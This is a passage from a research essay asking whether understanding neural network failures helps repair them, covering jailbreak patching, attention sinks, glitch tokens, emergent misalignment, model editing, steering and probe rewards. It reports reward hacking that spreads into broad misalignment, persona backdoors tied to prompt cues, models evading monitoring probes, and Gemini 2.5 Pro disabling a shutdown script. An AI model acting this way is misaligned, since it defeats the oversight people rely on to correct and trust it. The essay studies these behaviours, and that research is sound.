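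Whether the extra effort for attackers matters therefore depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose attackers need T days to find a new universal jailbreak after the last one is blocked, and the developer needs D days to notice and block the new one. Attackers then have a working jailbreak D/(T + D) of the time. If T is 1 and D is 2, that is 67%. If a patch makes the search 40 times as long, the share falls to 2/42, or about 5%. But if the developer takes 40 days to respond, the share is 50% even with the longer search. A patch that slows attackers is a substantial repair only if the developer also watches for new attacks and blocks them quickly. For the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, even 5% may be too much.

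AI companies increasingly treat jailbreaks as a risk to rank and manage. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Business Standard reports that two of the framework's four criteria are how easily people can discover a jailbreak and how easily they can use it. The other two concern what the jailbreak lets the model do.

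Strong safeguards on one model also do little to stop an attacker who can switch to another. Grok and Gemini were far easier to break in FAR.AI's tests, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards cheaply. The UK institute's 2025 report put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, patching the leading models can delay wide access to a dangerous ability by months. The institute argues that even a temporary delay gives governments and companies useful time to strengthen their defences.

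## Which failures were repaired because someone understood the cause?

Adversarial training and jailbreak filters reduce failures even though researchers don't agree on why those failures happen. The best cases for the view that understanding helps with repairs come from how developers design and train networks. The counterfactual test for each case is whether somebody would have made the same change about as soon without the explanation.

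### Gradients that vanish

In a deep network, a weight's effect on the loss has to pass through every later layer, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and reuses the same weights at each step, has one factor for every step. If h_t is the network's internal state after step t, then

∂L/∂h_0 = ∂L/∂h_T · f_T · f_(T−1) · … · f_1

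where f_t measures how strongly the state after step t depends on the state before it. If 50 factors are all 0.9, their product is about 0.005, and the start of the sequence has almost no influence on training. If they are all 1.1, the product is about 117. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that exploding signals make the weights oscillate, while vanishing ones make learning extremely slow or impossible. Standard recurrent networks could not connect events more than 5 to 10 steps apart.

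People noticed that deep and recurrent networks were hard to train before they could explain why. Experiments had shown the difficulty by the early 1990s, according to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). His student Sepp Hochreiter worked out the reason in 1991.

The repair follows almost directly from the analysis, because multiplying a value by the same factor at every step leaves it unchanged only if that factor is 1. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It stores information in a cell that passes its value to itself through a connection of weight 1, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes. Small learned switches, called gates, control what enters and leaves the cell.

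This case passes the counterfactual test well. Someone who knew only that long sequences triggered the failure would have had little reason to try a self-connection of exactly that strength. Schmidhuber had partly overcome the problem in 1991 by pre-training a stack of recurrent networks without labels, so the LSTM was not the only way forward. He is not a neutral historian of the LSTM, but the argument from the product of factors doesn't depend on his account of the history.

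Later designers applied the same explanation to layers. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that highway networks extended gates from time steps to layers, which made very deep networks trainable. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio used the explanation in 2010 to choose starting weights. If a neuron adds up n inputs, random weights with a variance of about 1/n keep the signal roughly the same size from layer to layer, so the factors start out near 1.

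Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + F(x) and multiplies the gradient by 1 + F′(x). If F′(x) is 0.05 in each of 50 layers, the product of these factors is about 11, compared with practically zero without the connections. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, describe residual connections as a way to stabilise training and reduce vanishing gradients. It is less clear that understanding vanishing gradients led to their invention. Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced them in 2015, doubted that vanishing gradients made their plain deep networks hard to train, because another technique, batch normalisation, already kept the signals at a healthy size.

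### Attention with nowhere to go

Modern language models are transformers, which use attention to decide which earlier tokens matter for the next prediction. An attention head gives each earlier token j a score a_j and turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

s_j = exp(a_j) / Σ exp(a_k)

An attention head's weights always sum to one. If a head scores three tokens at −3 each, meaning that none is relevant, each still gets a third of the attention. When no token is relevant, the head therefore has to put its weight somewhere harmless, often on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

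Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) arrived at this explanation in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while investigating a failure. A model that writes a long text stores intermediate results for every earlier token, which fills up memory. Keeping only the results for the most recent tokens saves memory, but when Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and a 65,000-token book, predictions collapsed as soon as the first tokens dropped out. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

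Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60, so the tokens mattered for their position rather than their meaning. Every later token can attend to the first ones, which makes them a convenient place to put surplus attention. Removing them removes most of the softmax denominator and inflates all the other weights.

The repair needed no retraining. Models that kept four initial tokens ran stably on more than 4 million tokens of text, and ran up to 22 times faster than the usable alternative, which recalculates everything in the window for each new token. On a continuous stream of school science questions, the 70-billion-parameter chat model answered 0.12% correctly when it kept only recent tokens and 91.37% when it also kept the initial ones. The repair stopped the collapse, but the model still cannot use anything that has left the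 window.

Someone could have found this quick repair without the theory, because the timing of the collapse pointed to the first tokens and keeping them is easy to try. The explanation mattered more for the redesign that followed. It implied that a model trained with a dedicated sink would no longer need several ordinary tokens as sinks. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training three small models from scratch. One had a learned sink token at the start of every training text. Another had an extra 1 in the denominator of the softmax, an idea Evan Miller had published earlier in 2023. The table gives each model's perplexity when it keeps recent tokens plus a few from the start. For the model with a sink token, the first token kept is the sink.

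| Model | Recent only | Plus 1 initial | Plus 2 | Plus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Extra 1 in the softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The prediction held for the learned token, though the standard model did almost as well with one or two initial tokens. The fixed 1 helped less because that model still used other tokens as sinks.

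Released models now use a learned version of the extra term. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has its own number b, which changes the formula to

s_j = exp(a_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(a_k))

In the example with three irrelevant tokens, setting b to 0 would give it 87% of the weight and leave about 4% for each token. This lets the head attend to almost nothing.

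Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same term in a model where 39 of the 48 layers attend to only the latest 128 tokens. In tests on a smaller model, the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, was 57.3 when all layers could attend to the whole text. It fell to 54.9 with mostly short windows and rose to 58.3 when Xiaomi added the sink term. The term did not change the score on school mathematics problems. Xiaomi adopted the design because it worked in these tests, and notes that researchers are still studying the theory behind sinks.

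The term's benefit depends on the rest of the design. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the term brought no clear or consistent improvement and that some heads kept using the first token, so MiniMax left it out. Even where the term works, heads still have excess attention to discard. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that 34% to 48% of all attention in OpenAI's smaller model goes to the extra term. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's models still rely on unusually large activations at the first token because the term can absorb attention but cannot carry information.

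Qiu and colleagues found a different repair by training and comparing more than 30 variants of attention with gates in different places. The best variant multiplies each head's output by a learned value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so the head can attend to something and then discard the result. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. After the researchers extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the standard model. The difference was tiny at lengths the models had trained on.

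This weakens the claim that the repair depended on the diagnosis, because a large enough search also found a repair. But the search took a lot of compute and could draw on earlier work. Bondarenko and colleagues had already used gates in 2023 to help attention heads "do nothing", a phrase from their paper's title.

The designers of the sink token and the extra softmax term needed to know only that attention weights must sum to one. A detailed account of the mechanism came much later, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), which traces the sink in that old model to three interacting components. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. The paper also concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all models.

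Image models have a similar problem. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some patches in plain background areas had abnormally large activations, which appeared as specks in maps of what the model attends to. They concluded that the model was reusing these patches as working space. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) summarises their evidence, which is that such patches hold little information about their own part of the image but encode the image as a whole.

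Darcet and colleagues therefore added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input. The specks disappeared in models trained with registers, and these models did better at tasks that need an answer for every part of the image. Without the diagnosis, a developer would more likely have smoothed the maps afterwards, leaving the model's computation unchanged. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later located the neurons that create the large activations and edited those activations directly, so that an existing model could have registers without retraining.

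### Tokens that training left out

Glitch tokens have the simplest cause of any failure in this section, a token list that does not match the training text. A token's input embedding affects the loss only when the token occurs in the training text. If it never does, the slope of the loss with respect to that embedding is zero, so gradient descent does not update it.

More training on the same text therefore cannot help. A developer who knew only which strings trigger the failure could patch it by blocking them, but would need a new list for every new model. Knowing the cause allows a better repair by choosing the tokens from the text the model will train on, counting how often each occurs, and dropping the rare ones or adding text that contains them. ByT5 and SpaceByte, two designs that Land and Bartolo cite, eliminate the token list by reading text as raw bytes.

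This repair depended only partly on knowing the cause. A company that replaces its token list for another reason, such as better coverage of other languages, would also remove the old glitch tokens, though it might create new ones. Knowing the cause also did not make developers act on it. The explanation was a tentative suggestion in early 2023, and Land and Bartolo were still finding under-trained tokens in many models in 2024.

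### Training that rewards cheating

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, can have the same effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to.

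According to one hypothesis, rewarding a model for cheating when nothing in the prompt permits it makes the model more like an assistant that does not care about rules, and such an assistant would misbehave elsewhere too. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment in ordinary tests.

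This suggests a strange repair, asking for the bad behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on four kinds of flawed training data. In one, every example solution to a programming problem passed the visible test by cheating. The researchers added an instruction to each training prompt, for example that the code should work only on the provided test case. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, although it was trained only on cheating solutions.

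Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, did much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts does not alone explain the result. The more an instruction made the model misbehave before training, the better it tended to work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The method was also sensitive to wording. In a test with mathematics problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

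In November 2025 Anthropic reported a test of the idea in its own reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the scores its answers receive. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable substantially reduced the broader misalignment, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). That paper adds that Anthropic has used the method in training its production models. *Shallow Beliefs* likewise found later that models that learned to hack under such prompts had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

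A developer probably wouldn't ask a model to cheat without some theory of why that would help, so the hypothesis did contribute to the repair. But it may be wrong about why the repair works. *Shallow Beliefs* tested it by training a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief far more often than before, even in debates and under adversarial questioning. But the training did not prevent the misalignment, as it should have done, as well as the prompts did, if the belief were what protects a model.

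Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that the prompts partly tie the bad behaviour to a cue. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler, with and without a prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked their name, models trained without the prompt identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten models trained with it did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers included the prompt again at test time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

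Their training examples were written in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from answers it writes itself. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this in another experiment that trained models to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, the exact training prompt produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the training prompt produced none. Anthropic's use of the method is therefore probably safer than the Hitler experiment suggests, but not free of the problem.

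Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the mechanism inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful training. They identified the ten of its 2.1 million features that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and traced the features to web texts about villains and domination.

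This explanation is well tested at the level of mechanism, but the repair Wang and colleagues recommend does not use it. They trained the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. A developer who knew nothing about personas could have started by training on more good data.

The features helped more with detection, which counts against the thesis. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad. The ordinary misbehaviour test still gave a score of zero at that point, and detected no problem until 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. However, Wang and colleagues knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and they describe their case as relatively easy.

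Retraining on good data also leaves some misalignment behind. After Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, it passed the standard test. But when they asked it to format its answers like code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. Mixing in good data from the start hid the problem more thoroughly. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 25% in the code format.

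### A repair with the wrong explanation

Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, shows that a false explanation can also lead to a working repair. Deep networks were slow and delicate to train. Ioffe and Szegedy blamed "internal covariate shift", meaning that each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers before it learn. Their remedy rescales every feature x over the current batch of training examples, using the batch's mean μ and standard deviation s:

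x′ = (x − μ) / s

The network then learns a new scale and offset for each feature. The method made training faster and became standard.

Three years later, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, found no link between batch normalisation's benefit and reduced covariate shift. When they added changing random noise after the normalisation, the layers' inputs became less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, but the noisy network still trained better. They argue that the method smooths the loss, so the slope at one point remains a good guide a little further on and training can take larger steps. Several other ways of normalising had a similar effect.

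Researchers have not settled on a new explanation for why batch normalization works. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the gain to training the length and direction of the weights separately. The thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another proposal, that batch normalization favours shallow paths early in training in networks with residual connections. *Dive into Deep Learning* says that the original explanation seems invalid but still recommends batch normalization.

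Ioffe and Szegedy's theory led them to batch normalisation, so it would pass a careless version of the counterfactual test. But the theory was false, and it helped by giving them an idea about what to change. A repair that works therefore does not confirm the explanation behind it. The explanation of vanishing gradients has other support, since it follows from the arithmetic of training, and Xiao and colleagues checked theirs by swapping in line breaks and by training new models. Inoculation prompting is closer to batch normalisation, because the repair worked but the proposed explanation failed a direct test.

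### What the successful repairs have in common

In each successful case, the cause was a design choice, such as the strength of a connection, the softmax formula, the token list or the training prompt. Designers could change that one thing, train again and compare the results. Retraining the last layer of a network that relies on a shortcut has the same advantage. Knowing the cause was enough for most of these repairs, and studies of the internal mechanism usually came afterwards.

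The causes could also be removed without losing anything useful. A model doesn't need a head that is forced to spread its attention over irrelevant words, or a token list containing strings that never appear in its training data. By contrast, the proposed causes of adversarial examples, such as fragile features and overlapping ones, also contribute to the network's performance.

These cases cannot show how often explanations lead to repairs, because people remember the explanations that worked. Goodfellow and colleagues also started from a reasonable diagnosis, but the less linear networks they tried did not train well.

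The other common feature is that nobody was trying to make the repaired network fail. An LSTM only has to work on the sequences it is given, and nobody searches for a text that makes an attention sink fail. A repair can therefore be good enough even if rare failures remain. Inoculation prompting is the exception, because users choose what to type. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its training prompt may almost never do so by accident, but a user who guesses the wording could make it misbehave at will.

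## Do repairs based on a model's internals beat repairs made without them?

Knowing the cause was enough to repair vanishing gradients and attention sinks, but some researchers hope that knowing the mechanism will allow more precise repairs, which change only the computations behind a failure. Researchers need to compare these repairs with simpler ones, such as a new instruction or extra training, which may work at least as well. ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse without its usual refusal signal, worked better than ordinary refusal training in such a comparison. Results for other repairs are more mixed.

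### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Language models store facts, such as which city a landmark is in, and some are wrong or out of date. Retraining a large model to correct one fact is expensive, so researchers have developed model editing, which changes a small part of the weights. The obvious place to edit is where the model stores the fact.

Causal tracing is a method for finding that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise in the embeddings of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carried information about the fact. The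 tracing effect is the share of the loss that they restore:

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If one group of layers brought the probability back to 0.5, its tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 54%.

The developers of ROME, a well-known editing method, averaged tracing results over many facts to choose a layer to edit. ROME changes a single weight matrix in that layer so that the model completes the prompt with a new answer. For GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, they chose layer 6. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts success for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each at nine layers, and measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

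The edits averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer except the last. They often worked at layers where, according to tracing, the model did not store the fact. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are partly a ceiling effect. When edits work at nearly every layer, there is little variation for tracing to explain, and poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

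They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since a model builds up information gradually across layers. If so, the best place to change a fact may not be where the model stores it. An edit that works almost anywhere is also poor evidence that researchers have found the right component, although many studies had treated successful edits as such evidence.

Hase and colleagues studied only short factual prompts and two small models, and they still see some value in tracing. It had drawn attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better when it targets that token. Tracing helped people invent ROME, but they couldn't use it to determine which layer to edit for a particular fact.

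### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. To make a model bring up a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a developer adds a direction w to the activations h:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several ways of finding w with prompting and fine-tuning. They used two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (a), following the user's instruction (b) and fluency (c). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

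3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets no credit.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method that came close was one that Wu and colleagues had designed and trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels, were not competitive. Internals were more useful for recognising whether a text contained a concept. One of the best and simplest methods for this was the subtraction of averages that Yu and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. This goes against the thesis, since internals helped more with detecting something than with changing it, although recognising a known concept is easier than discovering a failure.

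In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated autoencoders. In earlier work, language models usually labelled the features. They instead matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and tuned the strength of each one separately. Steering then did nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches, so the result shows what good features can do but is weaker evidence about typical ones.

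They also point out that prompting has a built-in advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. A developer who only wants to change the behaviour therefore has a good reason to use a prompt. But AxBench tested whether a model would add a harmless topic on request. Many repairs have to stop behaviour that continues despite instructions, as with jailbreaks, and prompting's lead may be smaller there.

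### Features that people can read

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Contrary to the team's expectations, classifiers built on a few readable features largely failed to hold up better on unfamiliar data. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were more useful when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. For example, they revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person, and they helped auditors find a hidden objective. The team has since made autoencoders a lower priority.

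The results may be weak partly because the features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. An engineer who edited that feature might repair the model only for the kind of text they had studied.

Wu and colleagues mention an exception, a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues used autoencoders to stop models from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. No alternative they tested offered a better trade-off between removing the behaviour and preserving the models' other abilities.

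In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a method called SHIFT to correct a classifier that relied on a shortcut. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides whether a text is about a doctor or a nurse partly from the person's gender. SHIFT identifies the autoencoder features that contribute to the decision. A person then checks what each feature responds to and switches off those that should not matter, such as detectors of feminine pronouns. The classifier generalised better afterwards.

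Group DRO and last-layer retraining need examples that break the shortcut, and labels that identify them. SHIFT instead uses a person's judgement about the features, so in principle it could work even if every nurse in the training data were a woman and every doctor a man, leaving no exceptions to rebalance. This makes it one of the better candidates for a repair that requires understanding the mechanism. However, if the cue is as obvious as pronouns, a developer could delete them from the text. The person can also misread a feature, as with the neuron that could stand for either "doctor" or "male".

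Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight practitioners steered an image model. All eight corrected both of its faults, though some hadn't identified the fault or the component responsible.

### Probes as a source of rewards

The largest recent claim for a repair based on internals comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report reducing hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact, by 58% in Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The model did about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

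Reinforcement learning could teach a model to make fewer false claims, but something has to check each claim, and web searches are slow and expensive. Prasad and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check about 5 million of Gemma's claims once, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, correct or retract it. Two more probes score the corrections and retractions, and their scores are the main part of the reward. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so Gemma cannot raise its score during training just by changing its own activations.

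The monitoring continues after training. When a probe flags a claim, the system inserts a correction or retraction into the answer, and the model continues from there. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the paper, only 10 of the 58 percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 come from the insertions' effect on the rest of the answer, because a model that has just corrected itself is more careful and doesn't build on the error. The remaining 12.5 points come from fixing or withdrawing the flagged claims.

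The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, out of roughly 64 claims. The trained model made 15.8 on its own and 9.6 with the insertions. Subtracting the net number that the insertions dealt with leaves about 7.4. The table compares the system with simpler versions.

| System | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Trained model, no monitoring | 10% |
| Original model with monitoring and insertions | about 31% |
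| Model fine-tuned on the reward probes' data, with monitoring and insertions | 39.4% |
| Model trained on probe rewards, with monitoring and insertions | about 57% |
| The same, choosing from 32 candidate insertions each time | 58% |

More than half of the 58% reduction in false claims was therefore possible without training the model. Training on probe rewards then removed about two fifths of the remaining false claims. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin, though Prasad and colleagues evaluated only one fine-tuning run.

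Every row with monitoring also depends on probes, so none is a baseline without internals. Prasad and colleagues tried such a baseline by asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in words. Among 256 candidates, the corrections the probes chose succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the ones Gemma graded highest. In an earlier version of the project, training the model on its own verbal grades made it hallucinate more. The model's activations evidently contained information about accuracy that was missing from its grades. This is the study's best evidence for using internals.

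The other natural baseline is Gemini with web search, which supplied the probes' labels. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring 300 training steps this way would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. They did not run the Gemini version, which might have produced a better model. As with the one-step attack on image classifiers and with ReFAT, the clearest benefit of looking inside the network was that the repair took fewer resources.

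The researchers needed little understanding of the mechanism. They had to know that a model's activations can indicate whether a claim is true, which earlier studies had shown, but not how the model computes this or why it makes false claims anyway. The same was true of the probe that Anthropic uses against jailbreaks. Prasad and colleagues call the mechanisms behind the improvement "elusive", and Goodfire offers only possible reasons, such as that earlier training may have rewarded making things up confidently. The result is evidence that reading a model's internals leads to better repairs, but much weaker evidence that explaining them does.

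The repaired system still makes many mistakes. Its monitoring caught 56% of the false claims, and the model properly fixed or retracted 58% of those. The probes also flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer. Before training, the model stood by 29% to 44% of these true claims, but after training it almost never did. The 58% figure already accounts for this damage. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the text that followed. In one, the model repeatedly discussed a real court case and then retracted what it had said because it did not know of any such case.

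Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. Two other studies tested similar probes on different problems. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used a probe on a frozen model to reward another model for writing useful training tasks. A probe could be accurate on held-out examples and still give all the new tasks nearly the same score, which left the other model almost nothing to learn from. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models easily evaded simple probes as their answers grew longer, while probes with an attention layer were harder to evade. Most of Goodfire's probes have a design similar to these attention probes,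 which may partly explain why they kept working.

### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

Results like these have divided interpretability researchers. Nanda and his colleagues used to aim to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In 2025 they argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a task that matters for safety, try the simplest methods first and turn to a model's internals only if those fail. One of their own investigations supports this approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Where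 internals do help, they argue, partial understanding has been enough, as when Anthropic weakened a model's evaluation awareness by subtracting one direction.

Goodfire wants to use internals much earlier, during training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and start again. Each example teaches several things at once. A maths solution written in pirate slang teaches both the maths and the slang, so developers have to accept both or leave the example out. Goodfire proposes splitting each training update into readable features, so that developers could keep the maths and reject the slang.

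The best argument for this proposal is emergent misalignment, because reading the insecure code gave little hint of what a model would learn from it. A tool that showed what a model was about to learn from each example could prevent such a failure without anyone thinking of the right test. But the proposal is still mostly a plan. Goodfire acknowledges that just removing the pirate direction from the updates fails, because the model learns the slang another way, and says that other algorithms avoid this problem. It also acknowledges that better data could solve the pirate example.

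Orgad and colleagues are more concerned with how researchers judge their results than with which methods they use. They value an explanation for the decisions it leads to, so they want researchers to test those decisions against prompting and fine-tuning. Other areas of machine learning improved by competing on shared benchmarks, but interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. A method can do best in those comparisons and still be less useful than a well-written prompt, as AxBench found for steering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

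David Bau, who worked on SHIFT with Marks, defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Two examples from Orgad and colleagues support his view. A 2021 study described certain transformer layers as a kind of memory. It recommended no particular action, but it influenced later editing methods, including ROME. Research on induction heads, components that help transformers learn from examples in a prompt, influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model. A rule that every project must soon beat a baseline might have ended both lines of work.

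These positions overlap more than the dispute suggests. Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should do open-ended research, but thinks too many people already prefer it. The team recommends checking after about two weeks whether a project is leading anywhere. Orgad and colleagues don't ask every study to be useful immediately, and Goodfire says it can make progress without a complete account of any model.

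The main disagreement is about where the next important failures will come from. Almost all comparisons have involved a concept, fact or failure that somebody had already described. This favours simple methods, because a developer who can describe a failure can usually write an instruction against it or collect examples of it. Nanda's team similarly concluded that a purpose-built dataset works better than autoencoders once researchers know what they want to study. Repairs based on internals are more likely to do better when nobody can describe the problem in advance, as with a shortcut that has no exceptions in the data or something the model learned from the data that nobody knew was there, but researchers have run few direct comparisons on such problems.

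## What do developers do when a deployed model misbehaves and the cause is unclear?

A company whose deployed model is misbehaving has to act within days, whereas researchers can spend months comparing ways to explain a failure. The company can return to an earlier version, restrict what the model can access, retrain it, or look for the cause first.

### Trial and error before launch

The most detailed evidence on how developers usually work concerns unreleased models. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations. All considered the same hypothetical case, in which an intern has trained a network on photographs from the web to tell blind people which room they are in, and the practitioner has to decide whether the company can release it. The researchers built several faults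 into the case. For instance, every living room in the training photographs had a television, and the polished web photographs looked little like the ones users would take at home.

Participants typically began with a table showing which rooms the network confused with which. Experienced participants then tried different architectures, training settings and ways of processing the data, kept whatever scored best, and looked closely at the photographs last. One described trying architectures as something to do "dumbly at the beginning". Less experienced participants usually started with the data because they knew it best.

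Many participants suspected a cause, for example that the network missed unusual beds because its training data included too few of them. Most would have tested their idea by making the correction, retraining and checking whether the results improved. Only three proposed testing the idea before making the correction. One of these suspected that the network associated white surfaces with kitchens, and would have masked everything else in the photograph to see whether the kitchen score rose. Balayn and colleagues think such tests would probably take less effort than retraining for every idea. The tests would also provide better evidence, since new data can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause.

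To fix the failures, participants proposed changing the data, the training settings, the architecture, or the system around the model, for example by adding a hand-written rule that overrides weak predictions. Their choice depended partly on which changes they knew how to make. One participant with little experience of image models wanted to change the model but would have needed to understand it better first.

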